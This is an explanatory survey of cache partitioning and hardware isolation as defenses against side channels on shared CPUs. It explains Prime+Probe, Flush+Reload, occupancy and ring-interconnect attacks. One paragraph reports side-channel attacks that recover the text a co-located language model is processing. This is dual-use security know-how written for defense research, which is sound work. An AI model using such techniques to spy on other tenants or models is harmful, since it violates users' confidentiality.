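# Cache partitioning and hardware resource isolation as defenses against side channels on shared CPUs and GPUs

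## How can one tenant learn from a cache it shares with another?

Cache partitioning techniques divide a processor's cache, the small, fast memory close to its computing cores, among the programs that use it. They are part of hardware resource isolation, which also divides other shared parts of a chip. Security researchers care about both because a shared cache can leak information from one program to another despite the operating system's barriers between them.

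The problem matters most in cloud computing, where a provider rents parts of one machine to customers who have no reason to trust each other. Each customer, or tenant, usually gets a virtual machine (VM), a software imitation of a whole computer, and a control program called a hypervisor keeps the VMs' memory separate. But the VMs still share caches, memory controllers and internal wiring. Tenants that share a graphics processor (GPU) face the same problem. A tenant cannot read its neighbor's data directly, but it can time its own work and notice when the neighbor has slowed it down. A side channel is a path by which a program unintentionally reveals information through effects like this.

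### How a cache is organized

Caches exist because main memory is slow. On Intel processors, a read typically takes about 4 clock cycles from a 32 KiB first-level (L1) cache, about 40 from a last-level cache (LLC) of several megabytes, and more than 150 from main memory, according to *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* by Liu, Yarom and colleagues. A program that can time its reads precisely can tell where the data came from, and cache attacks require little more than this ability.

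Each core normally has its own L1 cache and mid-sized L2 cache, while all the cores share the LLC. Two tenants on different cores therefore share the LLC. Two tenants on the same core also share its L1 and L2, either because they take turns or because simultaneous multithreading (SMT) lets the core run two programs at once. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) notes that hypervisor vendors advise against putting two tenants on one core, so most of the concern is about the LLC.

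Data moves in and out of a cache in lines, usually of 64 bytes. To avoid searching the whole cache at every access, the hardware uses each line's address to assign it to one set. Each set has a fixed number of places for lines, called ways. Intel also splits its large LLCs into slices, one per core, and an undocumented function of the address selects the slice. The 20 MiB LLC in the server that Liu and colleagues tested has eight slices of 2,048 sets, with 20 ways in each set.

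The problem appears even in a much smaller cache, such as one with 4 sets and 4 ways, or 16 lines in all. If the lines of main memory are numbered from 0, line *n* goes into the set given by the remainder of *n* divided by 4. Lines 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 all belong in set 2, which has room for four of them. When the fifth arrives, the cache removes one of the others, usually the one that has gone unused the longest.

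### What an observer sees in the small cache

Suppose a victim keeps a table of eight entries in lines 40 to 47 and looks up one of them according to a secret digit from 0 to 7. An observer, a tenant on another core, has filled the cache with its own lines 100 to 115. The secret digit is 6, so the victim reads line 46. Dividing 46 by 4 leaves 2, and line 46 pushes the observer's line 102 out of set 2:

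| | Way 0 | Way 1 | Way 2 | Way 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 0 | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 |
| Set 1 | 101 | 105 | 109 | 113 |
| Set 2 | 46 (victim) | 106 | 110 | 114 |
| Set 3 | 103 | 107 | 111 | 115 |

The observer now reads its own lines again and times the reads. Reads from sets 0, 1 and 3 are fast, but those from set 2 are slow. This is Prime+Probe, the best-known conflict attack. The observer's lines 102, 106, 110 and 114 form an eviction set, a group that together pushes anything else out of set 2. The observer has learned that the victim touched set 2, so the victim read line 42 or 46 and the digit is 2 or 6. This gives the observer two of the secret's three bits. Lecture notes from TU Graz (2025) likewise say that the technique requires no memory in common with the victim but resolves nothing finer than a set.

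An observer can still learn a great deal by watching one cache set over time. Liu and colleagues placed observer and victim in separate VMs on separate cores. The victim ran GnuPG, an encryption program, to decrypt a file with an ElGamal key. Its algorithm worked through a secret exponent bit by bit, squaring a number for every bit and adding a multiplication only when the bit was 1, so the interval between squarings revealed the bit. In the set that held the squaring code, the observer saw pauses of around six time slots for a 0 and 16 or 17 for a 1. The researchers discarded 46 of 817 recordings on a desktop machine and 297 of 959 on the server because the exponent came out clearly too long or too short, and many of the rest contained some wrong bits. The attack also depended on the processors' LLC holding a copy of everything in the private caches. Pushing a line out of the LLC also removed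 it from the victim's L1 cache, so the victim's next use of it had to pass through the LLC, where the observer could detect it.

Memory shared between the observer and the victim removes the remaining ambiguity. Operating systems often keep a single copy of a program library and let every program read it. Suppose the victim's table is in such a library. In Flush+Reload, the observer evicts line 46 from the cache, waits, and then reads it. A fast read means that someone else has brought the line back. Doing this for each of the eight lines reveals all three bits of the digit. Yarom and Falkner (2013), in *Flush+Reload*, recovered on average 96.7% of the bits of a secret key from one signature or decryption, and tested the attack both between programs on one system and between separate VMs. Keeping tenants from sharing memory pages prevents the attack. Liu and colleagues noted that virtualization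 vendors already advised this, and knew of no cloud provider that did otherwise.

Programs on personal computers still share memory, and tables with a secret index are common. A language model, for example, looks up each token (a word or part of a word) in a table with one row per token. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, monitored those rows with Flush+Reload and reconstructed the text that a model on the same machine was processing, with an average edit distance from the true text of 5.2% for the output and 17.3% for the input. The spying program had to share the model file with the victim, which a cloud tenant should not be able to do. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, needed only shared library code, which they used to detect when a lookup took place. They observed the lookup itself with Prime+Probe on the L1 cache, from a program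 on the same physical core. Many tokens look alike at that resolution, just as 2 and 6 do above, but English is predictable enough that a language model trained for the purpose could pick the reading that made sense.

In an occupancy attack, the observer measures only how much of its data has been evicted, not which sets it was evicted from. In the small cache, it would time all sixteen reads together and find one line missing whatever the digit was, so it would learn nothing about the digit. But a victim that opens a web page might displace 3 lines, then 11, then 5, and that sequence can identify the page. Shusterman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Website Fingerprinting Through the Cache Occupancy Channel*, used JavaScript on one web page to identify the sites open in other tabs or in another browser. Browser makers had already reduced the precision of their clocks to hinder cache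 attacks. The occupancy attack still worked, with lower accuracy, in the Tor Browser, whose clock ticks only ten times a second.

Researchers disagree about whether occupancy can also reveal a cryptographic key. *Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy* (Chakraborty, Saha and colleagues, 2023) reports that simulated observers identified which benchmark program a neighbor was running on every secure cache design tested for this except one. They also recovered a full AES encryption key from MIRAGE, a design that evicts lines at random. *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE* (Cao and Saileshwar, 2025) traces the key recovery to a mistake in the simulation, which restarted its random number generator from the same value before every encryption. With a fresh value each time, chance evictions shifted the observer's timings by around 100,000 cycles, compared with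 a few thousand from the victim, and the observer could not recover the key. Cao and Saileshwar accept that occupancy leaks something in any cache without partitions, and their correction covers only MIRAGE. On two other randomized designs, CEASER-S and ScatterCache, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the simulated attack narrowed down the key without recovering it, and they cite earlier work that used occupancy to tell two keys apart.

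### Lasting state and momentary contention

All these observations depend on state the victim leaves behind. Line 46 stays in set 2, and line 102 stays out, until a later access changes that, so the observer can look afterwards. *Lord of the Ring(s)* (Paccagnella, Luo and Fletcher, 2021) distinguishes such lasting state, which arises because storage is limited, from momentary contention, which arises because bandwidth is limited. In contention, two requests need the same path at the same moment, so one of them waits, and a moment later no trace of the wait remains. *BETA* (2024), a paper on automated searches for timing leaks, calls the two kinds "persistent" and "volatile" channels.

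This distinction determines which defenses can work. An operating system can erase the state by flushing (emptying) a cache before the next tenant runs on a core. Flushing does not help in the LLC, because tenants on different cores use it at the same time. The remedy there is to divide the cache so that one tenant's lines cannot displace another's. Even if each tenant gets two of the four ways in the small cache, however, both tenants' requests may still travel to it along the same path.

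On many Intel processors that path is the ring interconnect, which joins the cores, the LLC slices and the memory controller. Paccagnella and colleagues showed that an observer on another core can detect a victim's traffic on the ring because it slightly delays the observer's own reads. The attack works with SMT switched off, caches flushed between security domains (groups of programs that trust one another), the LLC partitioned and no shared memory. They used it to recover key bits from vulnerable implementations of the cryptographic schemes RSA and EdDSA, and the timing of a user's keystrokes. Flushing the victim's caches, which is meant as a defense, helped the key attack by forcing the victim's next reads onto the ring, where the observer can detect them.

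### Side channels and covert channels

Before attacking any victim, the same researchers built a covert channel over the ring. In a covert channel, one program deliberately sends bits by varying its use of a shared component, and a cooperating program in a security domain that should be separate receives them. Their channel carried more than 4 megabits per second. Liu and colleagues had earlier reached 1.2 megabits per second through the LLC of a desktop machine, with 22% of the bits in error. On their server, the error rate fell below 1% at 600 kilobits per second.

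A working covert channel proves that isolation has failed, since information crosses a boundary that the system claims to enforce, but it does not prove that anyone can read a victim's secrets. A willing sender can agree with the receiver to touch set 2 for a 1 and set 3 for a 0, and can repeat each access until the message gets through. A victim touches only what its computation requires, perhaps once, at a moment the observer has to guess. A carefully written victim could also read all eight table entries at every lookup and keep only the one it needs, so its accesses would reveal nothing about the digit even though the covert channel still worked.

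Deciding how much a covert channel matters therefore takes judgment, and experts have been wrong. In 2018, Ge and colleagues thought side channels over bandwidth-limited interconnects were "probably impossible to implement", because nobody had demonstrated one and bandwidth is such a coarse signal. The ring attack demonstrated one three years later. Ge and colleagues also warned that an ingenious attacker might turn a covert channel into a side channel, and that the Spectre attack, in which a processor briefly runs victim code it should not, relies on a covert channel to get the data out. They considered covert channels mostly irrelevant in a public cloud, since a malicious program in a VM can usually send its data over the internet anyway.

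In *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026) reviewed 83 papers from 2014 to 2024, containing 147 side-channel and 71 covert-channel attacks. They argue that covert-channel speed is only a proxy for what an observer can learn from a victim. That depends on how small a unit the observer can distinguish, how often it can look, how often it errs and how well the attack survives other activity on the machine. Of the papers to which the last factor applied, 37% did not evaluate it. A channel that reaches megabits per second on a quiet laboratory machine may be close to useless on a busy server, and many papers give the reader no way to tell whether it would be.

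### Judging a defense

Designers can divide a shared resource, giving each tenant its own sets, ways or bandwidth. They can also place addresses by a secret rule, so that an observer cannot work out which lines compete. Or a provider can stop sharing the resource, by reserving a core or a whole machine for one tenant, or by preventing tenants from sharing memory pages.

For any of these, it helps to ask what the defense divides, what stays shared, and how many tenants it can serve. Giving each tenant two ways of the small cache would keep line 46 from ever displacing line 102, so Prime+Probe and the occupancy attack would both fail. The tenants would still share the path to the cache, and they might share other structures that few people think of as part of it. A cache with four ways can serve at most four tenants, and the server above, with 20 ways, can serve at most 20, each with a twentieth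 of the cache.

Isolating tenants can reduce performance. A tenant confined to two of a cache's four ways loses half the cache, even when its neighbor is idle. Weiss and colleagues cite figures showing that switching off SMT can reduce a processor's performance by 25% to 35%. Cloud providers make money by keeping machines full, and Ge and colleagues concluded that providers would not accept a defense with a significant overall slowdown, however well it worked.

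## How does page coloring divide a cache, and what does it cost?

Page coloring divides a cache by its sets, so that two tenants never have lines in the same set. It needs no special hardware. The operating system, or the hypervisor on a machine that runs VMs, already decides which parts of main memory each tenant gets, and it uses that decision to divide the cache.

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses, the locations in memory. The system allocates physical memory in pages, usually of 4 KB, and pages that are neighbors in a program's virtual memory can lie anywhere in physical memory without any change to the program. An LLC uses a line's physical address to choose its set, so the system determines which sets a program uses when it chooses the program's physical pages.

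Suppose the small cache from the previous section, with 4 sets and 4 ways, is used with pages that hold two lines each. Page 20 then consists of lines 40 and 41, and page 21 of lines 42 and 43. Lines from even-numbered pages always go into sets 0 and 1, and lines from odd-numbered pages into sets 2 and 3, so the cache has two colors, even and odd. The system gives the victim only even pages and the observer only odd ones. The victim's eight-entry table now occupies pages 20, 22, 24 and 26. Entry 6, for example, is in line 52, which goes into set 0. The observer's lines are all in sets 2 and 3, so nothing the victim reads can displace them.

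### Counting the colors

In a real cache, the color consists of the address bits that help choose the set and also belong to the page number. The server that Liu and colleagues attacked has 2,048 sets in each slice of its LLC. With 64-byte lines and 4 KB pages, the bits of a physical address have these roles:

| Address bits | Role in the cache slice | Role in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Position within the line | Position within the page |
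| 6–11 | Set | Position within the page |
| 12–16 | Set | Page number |
| 17 and above | Not used to choose the set | Page number |

The system can choose a page's number but not the positions inside it, so it controls only bits 12 to 16 of the set. Five bits have 32 possible values, which gives 32 colors. The general formula is:

colors = sets × line size ÷ page size = 2,048 × 64 ÷ 4,096 = 32

The number of sets multiplied by the line size is 128 KB, so each contiguous 128 KB of memory has one line in every set. That is 32 pages of 4 KB, each with a different color. A 2 MB page is 16 times as long, so it has lines in every set, and the operating system can't choose a color for it.

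Ge and colleagues use an equivalent formula, in which the number of colors is the cache size divided by the product of the number of ways and the page size. A typical 32 KB L1 cache with 8 ways has only one color, so coloring cannot divide it.

Where coloring applies, tenants share no cache sets, so neither Prime+Probe nor an occupancy attack on that cache can work. Each tenant also keeps all the ways in its own sets, and 32 colors allow more partitions than the server's 20 ways would. Tenants with different colors cannot share pages, because a page has only one color. This rules out Flush+Reload between them, but the machine may need more memory for duplicate copies of common code.

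### The price in memory

Page coloring ties a tenant's share of the cache to its share of main memory. With 32 colors, a tenant that holds one can use only one page in 32, which is 8 GB on a server with 256 GB of memory. A tenant that needs 64 GB must take eight colors, and with them a quarter of the cache, even if its programs hardly benefit from caching. Similarly, a tenant that needs half the cache must take half the memory, even if 8 GB would be enough. Saileshwar, Kariyappa and Qureshi call page coloring inflexible for this reason in *Bespoke Cache Enclaves* (2021).

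In the tests reported in *A Software Cache Partitioning System for Hash-Based Caches* (Scolari, Bartolini and Santambrogio, 2016), a program's memory needs limited how little cache it could be given. The test machine had 6 GB of memory and 16 colors, so two colors provided 750 MB. Two of the eight benchmark programs needed about 800 MB, so each had to have at least three colors, even if it could have managed with less cache.

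Changing the division later is slow. A page's color depends on its physical location, so the system can change the color only by copying the page somewhere else. This takes about a microsecond per page, according to Scolari and colleagues, or roughly a quarter of a second per gigabyte. Some systems that use coloring for performance copy only the most heavily used pages. A security defense has to copy them all, because any page left behind still shares cache sets with the color's new owner.

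Fixed partitions suit machines that run the same programs for a long time. Xen Project's *Cache Coloring* describes page coloring as a Xen hypervisor feature that makes response times predictable on Arm systems. Fixed partitions are harder to use on a cloud server, where tenants of different sizes come and go.

### Hashed slices

Coloring became more complicated with Intel's Sandy Bridge processors, which introduced the undocumented hash function that selects a line's slice. The function combines many bits of the physical address to spread traffic evenly. Researchers have found that on processors where the number of slices is a power of two, each bit of the slice number is the exclusive-or (XOR) of certain address bits, which means it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

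Scolari and colleagues worked with a Xeon E5 1410, which has a 10 MB LLC in four slices. Without the hash, bits 12 to 18 would give it 128 colors. The researchers avoided bits 12 to 14 because these also choose the set in each core's private L2 cache, so a program confined to some of their values would lose part of its L2 as well. Without the hash, that would leave bits 15 to 18, or 16 colors. With the hash, only bits 15 and 16 of these choose a set within a slice. Bits 17 and 18 only contribute to the hash, along with higher bits that vary from page to page, so pages with the same values of bits 17 and 18 end up spread over all four slices.

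A system that ignored the hash would give a program a quarter of every slice instead of the intended sixteenth of the cache, and three other nominal colors would share the same sets. For performance, this only makes the partitions larger than planned, but for security it is a serious mistake because two tenants with different nominal colors could evict each other's lines. Using only bits 15 and 16, which do choose the set within a slice, avoids the problem but leaves just four colors.

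To get back to 16 colors, Scolari and colleagues worked out the hash function. They recorded which addresses evicted one another, then matched the results to physical slices by measuring which slice each core reached fastest, since that is its own. They defined a page's color as its two slice bits together with bits 15 and 16, and changed Linux to keep a separate list of free pages for each color. Each color covers 0.625 MB of cache in a single slice. They also recovered the hash function of an eight-core Xeon. They expected a more complicated function on processors whose core count is not a power of two, and left those for later work.

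The tests of this scheme measured performance, not whether it stopped an observer. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, could use pages of every color, so when neighboring programs read or wrote files, it put its buffers in colors that belonged to the program under test and disturbed that program's performance. Replacing some of the neighbors with programs that used files less made the results more regular, but a security defense has to account for the kernel's own use of the cache.

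### Coloring as a security defense

Ge and colleagues measured how much a shared kernel leaks. They added coloring to seL4, a small kernel with machine-checked proofs of correctness, and at first colored only the memory of user programs. One program could still signal to another by choosing which kernel requests to make, because each request left different traces in the cache. This covert channel carried a measured 0.79 bits per two-millisecond round, or about 395 bits per second. When they gave each security domain its own copy of the kernel in its own colors, the measured leak fell to 0.0006 bits per round.

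They also tested coloring against the attack on GnuPG's ElGamal decryption described in the previous section. The victim and observer ran on separate cores of an Intel Core i7-4700, and coloring gave each half the colors. The observer could see the victim's squarings without coloring, but detected none of the victim's cache activity once coloring was on. This is strong evidence because the researchers used a working attack on real hardware, and the defense left no signal in those cache sets that better statistics could recover.

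Page coloring slowed most programs in a suite of scientific benchmarks by less than 2% on the Intel machine and less than 1% on an Arm machine. The worst case on Arm was an image-rendering program, which ran 6.5% slower with half the cache and 2.5% slower with three quarters of it. These programs used about 220 MB of memory each, and programs that benefit more from a large cache would slow down more.

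Protecting only the secrets reduces the overhead of page coloring. In *Limiting cache-based side-channel in multi-tenant cloud using dynamic page coloring*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2011) began by attacking an encryption process in a virtualized system to show that the threat was real. In their design, the hypervisor receives a notice when an application begins a sensitive operation, and moves the data involved to an isolated color. The rest of the time, tenants share the cache normally. Moving a few pages this way takes microseconds, so recoloring no longer adds much overhead. The researchers built a preliminary version in Xen and said it "may eliminate" the side channel for the protected operations, a more cautious conclusion than Ge and colleagues could draw from their test.

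*STEALTHMEM* (Kim, Peinado and Mainar-Ruiz, 2012) avoids moving data between colors. It reserves a small set of cache lines for each core and ensures that other data never evicts them. The VMs on a core take turns using its reserved lines, and each loads its own sensitive data into them, such as a cipher's lookup tables. Reserving cache sets by coloring would normally make the matching pages of main memory unusable, but the prototype exploits properties of set-associative caches to keep all the memory in use.

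Kim and colleagues designed STEALTHMEM to defend against the kind of cache attack that had recovered full keys for AES, DES and RSA. It slowed the SPEC CPU2006 benchmarks by 5.9% and the protected versions of AES, DES and Blowfish by 2% to 5%. Adapting each cipher required changing 3 to 34 lines of code.

Both designs require someone to know what is secret. The attack on GnuPG detected the use of code, not a table, so a programmer who protected only tables would not have stopped it. Ge and colleagues argue that the operating system should separate domains whether or not applications cooperate, just as it already keeps one program from reading another's memory. This protection is more general, but it requires dividing all the memory by color, which has the drawbacks described above.

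### Restoring large pages

Ordinary page coloring, when applied to all of memory, prevents programs from using large pages, often called huge pages. These pages speed up programs with a lot of data. The processor keeps recent address translations in a small cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), and when a translation is missing, it has to search tables in memory. One TLB entry for a 2 MB page covers as much memory as 512 entries for 4 KB pages, so large pages make these searches less frequent.

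In *Colored Huge Pages*, Kostas, Gizopoulos and Karakostas (2026) ran six memory-intensive programs on an eight-core Intel i7-10700 alongside four processes that stressed the cache. With 4 KB pages and a shared cache, the programs took on average 1.41 times as long as they did alone. Coloring reduced their running time under this contention by 17.4%, while huge pages without coloring reduced it by 21%.

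Their design combines page coloring with huge pages. A colored huge page appears to the program as an unbroken 2 MB of virtual memory but consists of 512 small pages spaced regularly through physical memory. In a system with eight colors, using every eighth page gives the huge page a single color. Because the spacing is fixed, the processor can calculate each small page's address instead of looking it up.

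Taken literally, this would require 16 MB of unbroken free memory for every huge page, which is hard to find on a machine that has been running for a while. Kostas and colleagues therefore divide each huge page into eight runs of 64 small pages. Each run needs only a 2 MB block and can start independently of the others. If small pages are numbered from 0, page 100 is at position 36 in the second run, so the processor finds it 8 × 36 = 288 pages after that run's starting point. The runs can also have different colors. An earlier design gave each huge page a single color, and imitating it made one benchmark program 12% to 13% slower.

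Existing processors cannot do this calculation. To support it, each entry in the second-level TLB would have to store eight starting points instead of one, making its data part about eight times as large. The hardware that searches the translation tables would also have to fetch eight entries at a time, but these fit in one cache line, so one read is enough. The first-level TLB could stay as it is.

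The main performance figure, a 33.7% reduction in running time compared with 4 KB pages and a shared cache, is therefore a projection. Kostas and colleagues combined the translation overhead measured in their runs with ordinary huge pages and the benefit of isolation measured in their runs with 4 KB coloring. They consider the estimate pessimistic because it ignores the cache space that fewer table searches would free.

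An implementation of the software part in Linux 6.6 could still create every colored huge page that a 4.5 GB program needed when free memory was so scattered that 58% of physical memory was unavailable for ordinary huge pages. Designs with fewer, longer runs succeeded less often. When the system cannot find a suitable block, it falls back to coloring 4 KB pages.

Kostas and colleagues did not test any attacks, and they ran ordinary programs rather than VMs. Their color bits choose sets in both the private L2 cache and the LLC, so a program with five of the eight colors loses three eighths of its own core's L2. Dividing the L2 is useful if tenants take turns on a core, but if each tenant has its own cores, it wastes space that no neighbor could have observed.

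### What page numbers do not control

Coloring can only divide structures in which the physical page number determines where an entry goes. The L1 cache has only one color, so coloring can't divide it, nor can it divide the TLB or the branch predictor, which guesses which way a program will branch. If tenants take turns on a core, the system has to flush these structures at every switch. Ge and colleagues put the worst-case time to flush the L1 caches on their Intel machine at about 27 microseconds. A tenant typically runs for 10 to 100 milliseconds at a time, so this flush adds well under 1%. Flushing every cache on the machine would take about half a millisecond.

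Even a colored cache can leak through the hardware around it. In tests where domains took turns on an Intel core, coloring and flushing reduced the L2 covert channel from 2.7 bits per measurement to 0.05, which was still clearly detectable. The leak fell to 0.006 bits when the researchers disabled the data prefetcher, which loads data before a program requests it. They concluded that the prefetcher was the probable cause and that software needs more control over hidden parts of the processor like this one.

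Other shared structures, such as the banks of main memory, use different address bits, so colors that separate two tenants in the LLC may not separate them in those structures. A system can choose pages that separate tenants in several structures at once, as Microsoft's research design Marghera does for cloud servers. Researchers have also applied coloring to GPUs.

Page coloring cannot divide the time that a shared path or memory controller spends on each tenant's requests. When Scolari and colleagues ran pairs of multithreaded programs in separate colors, each program's miss rate stayed close to what it was when the program ran alone, but competition for cores and memory still slowed the programs considerably. The ring attack exploits this kind of delay.

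## What does Intel's Cache Allocation Technology keep apart, and what does it leave shared?

Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) divides a cache by its ways, which avoids the main drawbacks of page coloring. A tenant limited to some of the ways can use them in every set, so its physical pages can be anywhere in memory, its share of the cache does not depend on its share of memory, and it can use 2 MB pages. The undocumented hash that selects a slice does not affect the partition, because every slice is divided identically.

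Intel introduced CAT in its Haswell server processors in 2014 to control performance. Intel's specification for CAT and related features (Intel, 2025) lists uses such as prioritizing important VMs and containing "noisy neighbors", programs that slow others down by taking too much of a shared resource. Researchers soon asked whether CAT could also stop side channels.

### Classes and masks

CAT works through classes of service, which are numbered groups of programs with the same cache allocation. For each class, the operating system or hypervisor writes a bit mask into a register, with one bit per way. Programs in the class may place new lines only in ways whose bit is 1. In Intel's *Introduction to Cache Allocation Technology*, a class with less cache represents lower-priority work.

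Each logical processor (a core with SMT counts as two) has another register that holds its current class. When the hypervisor schedules a VM, it writes the VM's class into this register, and the hardware tags each of the VM's memory requests with that class. If a request misses in the LLC, the new line replaces one in the ways that the class's mask permits.

Changing how CAT divides the cache takes only a few register writes, whereas changing a partition made with page coloring requires copying memory. Lines already in the cache stay where they are until something replaces or flushes them.

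The first processors with CAT had only four classes, and each mask had to include at least two ways, all next to each other. The later Xeon E5 v4 family has processors with 16 classes. But some Skylake servers have only 11 ways in their LLC, so separate masks can serve at most 11 tenants, however many classes there are.

Masks may also overlap. Intel's *Usage Models for Cache Allocation Technology* explains that VMs with separate masks do not compete for LLC space, but that overlapping masks often give higher throughput. A security defense still needs separate masks, because tenants can evict each other's lines from any way they share.

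### Two tenants on a 16-way cache

Suppose a victim and an observer run on different cores and share a 16-way LLC. The hypervisor gives each of them half the ways:

| Tenant | Class | Mask (way 15 on the left, way 0 on the right) | Ways it may fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 1 | 0000 0000 1111 1111 | 0–7 |
| Victim | 2 | 1111 1111 0000 0000 | 8–15 |

The observer fills ways 0 to 7 of one set with its own lines. The victim then reads line 46, which belongs in that set and is not in the cache. The mask for class 2 permits only ways 8 to 15, so the cache puts the line in one of those, such as way 12. All eight of the observer's lines remain in the cache, so its timed reads are all fast. The same is true of every other set, so neither Prime+Probe nor an occupancy attack on the contents of this cache can work.

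If line 46 belongs to a library that the two tenants share, however, CAT has no effect on Flush+Reload. The mask controls only where the cache places new lines. When a program requests a line, the cache searches all 16 ways and returns it from whichever way holds it. After the observer flushes line 46, the victim's next use brings it back into way 12, and the observer's read is fast even though class 1 cannot place anything there.

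Intel lets each class find lines in other classes' ways because two programs that shared a library would otherwise need two copies of it in the cache, and the hardware would have to keep the copies consistent. Researchers have since designed caches that isolate hits as well as misses, but these require new hardware. On existing processors, operators have to combine CAT with a ban on sharing memory between tenants.

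### Pinning the secrets

Four classes are far too few for a cloud server. In *CATalyst* (2016), Liu, Ge and colleagues estimated that a provider might run up to 16 VMs per core, based on the smallest instance Amazon then rented out, so an eight-core processor could have 128. Fixed partitions would also give some VMs less cache than they need and others more.

CATalyst uses CAT to divide the cache into two regions, an ordinary one that all VMs share and a protected one that can be as small as two ways. The hypervisor reserves one class for the protected region, and every other class may fill only the ordinary ways. To protect a page of memory, the hypervisor switches to the reserved class, flushes the page from the cache, and reads it back so that its lines go into the protected ways. It then returns to an ordinary class. After that, no running program can place anything in the protected ways,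 so nothing can displace the page.

VMs in ordinary classes can still read a protected page quickly, because the cache serves hits from any way. CATalyst depends on this property, which also lets Flush+Reload work despite CAT, so the hypervisor prevents the attack by never giving the same protected page to two VMs.

This approach divides the protected region by pages, which allows many more partitions than there are classes. On the processors Liu and colleagues considered, one way of one slice holds 128 KB, or 32 pages. Two ways across eight slices hold:

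2 × 8 × 32 = 512 pages

That is 64 pages per core, or four for each of 16 VMs, which is usually enough for a cipher's tables or its most sensitive code. The hypervisor limits how many pages each VM can request, so no tenant can take them all.

Keeping a page in the protected ways requires several precautions. An interrupt during loading could bring unrelated data into those ways, so the hypervisor disables interrupts first. Before loading the page, it also brings the loading code and the address translations that code needs into the ordinary region. Some network cards can write directly into the LLC, so the hypervisor must use a separate mask to keep them out of the protected ways. Instructions that empty the whole cache already go through the hypervisor, which can block them. A VM can still flush its own protected pages, so the hypervisor reloads these when the VM shuts down.

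The researchers tested CATalyst on an eight-core Xeon E5-2618L v3 running the Xen hypervisor, and reserved two of the 20 ways in its 20 MB LLC. The victim was a version of GnuPG with the same weakness as in the earlier LLC attack. Without protection, an observer using Prime+Probe found a clear pattern in one cache set. Each squaring produced three or four active time slots, followed by a pause of three or four slots for a 0 bit, or 10 or 11 slots for a 1 bit. When GnuPG kept its squaring and multiplication code in a protected page, the observer could not find this pattern in any set.

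Losing two cache ways slowed 22 SPEC benchmarks by 0.7% on average and 12 PARSEC benchmarks by 0.5%. The largest slowdown was 6.5%, for omnetpp, a network simulator. When the protected region took up more than half the cache, three quarters of the benchmarks slowed by less than 6%, although one slowed by up to 45%.

Programs that use the protection also spend time moving data into and out of protected pages. AES encryption of a 5 MB file took 17.5% longer when the program moved the data in 5 KB pieces, but only 0.2% longer with 500 KB pieces. ElGamal decryption in GnuPG slowed by less than 0.5%.

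Like STEALTHMEM, CATalyst requires a programmer to identify the sensitive code and data. A tenant's other code and data still use the ordinary region of the cache. An observer there could use an occupancy attack to work out, for example, which web page a neighbor had opened, unless the whole browser fit into the few protected pages.

### Protecting whole containers

Sprabery, Evchenko and colleagues, in *Scheduling, Isolation, and Cache Allocation* (2018), wanted to protect whole programs without changing them. Their system is for VMs and containers, which are packaged programs that share the host's kernel. A tenant tells the provider which of its containers need isolation, and the provider runs those containers on a few cores with their own CAT partition. Other containers use the remaining cores and the rest of the cache.

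CAT blocks Prime+Probe between the two regions. Docker, a container system, normally stores one copy of each software component for all containers. To block Flush+Reload, the researchers modified it to store one copy per security domain, so tenants no longer share libraries in memory. With four domains of five containers each, this added at most 1.71 MB to a Tomcat web server that used about 230 MB, and 0.45 MB to a Redis database that used about 7 MB.

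Several tenants may still need the isolated region, so the system makes them take turns. All the cores in the region run the same tenant's programs at any one time. When that tenant's turn ends, one core signals the others to stop, waits for each to confirm, empties the partition, and then starts the next tenant on all of them. Without this coordination, one core could start the new tenant while another was still running the old one, and the two tenants could observe each other through the shared cache. SMT can stay on because only one tenant runs at a time.

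Emptying the partition is the hardest step. Intel provides no instruction that flushes a single CAT partition, and the instruction that flushes the whole cache would disrupt every other tenant. Flushing a program's memory address by address took up to ten times as long as the program's turn on the processor. For their tests, Sprabery and colleagues instead read a block of memory as large as the partition to push out its contents. To guarantee that this removes every line, a designer would have to know exactly where the undocumented hash sends each address.

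The test used two cores (four logical processors with SMT) and 4 of the LLC's 20 ways. When every tenant had constant work to do, the region lost around 20% of its useful processor time. The reported loss per tenant was 9.8% with two tenants, 3% with four and 1.7% with eight. It falls mainly because more tenants share the loss, so the provider still gets about a fifth less work from the region's cores.

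Sprabery and colleagues describe their system as secure "by construction" and ran no attacks against it. Their argument covers only caches, so it holds only if tenants share no other structure through which one can affect what another has in its cache.

### Partitioning only on suspicion

A provider could avoid most of the performance loss by partitioning the cache only when an attack seems to be under way. Yao, Fang and colleagues built such a system on a Xeon E5-2698 v4 with 16 classes (*Leveraging Cache Management Hardware for Practical Defense against Cache Timing Channel Attacks*, 2019). It measures each security domain's LLC occupancy 1,000 times a second using another Intel feature, Cache Monitoring Technology.

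In Prime+Probe, the victim's and observer's cache lines take turns displacing each other, so one side's share of the cache grows as the other's shrinks, in a regular rhythm. For every pair of domains, the system multiplies the two changes in occupancy between one measurement and the next. The product is negative when one domain gained and the other lost. The system then computes the frequency spectrum of these products, where a regular rhythm appears as a sharp peak.

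Known attacks produced peaks well above 100. Pairs of ordinary programs stayed below 5 about 80% of the time and came near 50 only about 2% of the time. The researchers set the threshold at 50, and the system detected every attacking pair within five analysis windows.

In a test with four VMs, two of them started a covert channel after about 188 seconds. The signal reached 126 at 192.5 seconds, and the system split the 20 cache ways between those two VMs, giving 9 to one and 11 to the other. The signal then stayed near zero for the rest of the hour. The other two VMs kept access to all 20 ways.

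False alarms led the system to partition 6% of the pairs of ordinary programs. None of these programs slowed by more than 5%, and some ran up to 9.2% faster because they no longer interfered with each other. Monitoring four domains used less than 4% of the processor's time.

This is weaker protection than a permanent partition because some information can leak before the system reacts. In the VM test, the signal took more than four seconds to build up. The monitoring hardware also cannot detect changes smaller than about 20 cache sets. Yao and colleagues argue that an attack on fewer sets would be noisy, but the attack on GnuPG read its pattern from one set. They also assume tenants share no memory, so the system does not address Flush+Reload.

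Attackers who know about the detector can try to hide the rhythm. When two cooperating programs waited for random times between bits, Yao and colleagues recovered the rhythm by removing the idle periods from the recording. An attacker could also flush its own cache lines to disguise changes in its occupancy. To counter this, they propose tracking how often suspicious programs use the flush instruction, or restricting access to it.

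### The directory behind the cache

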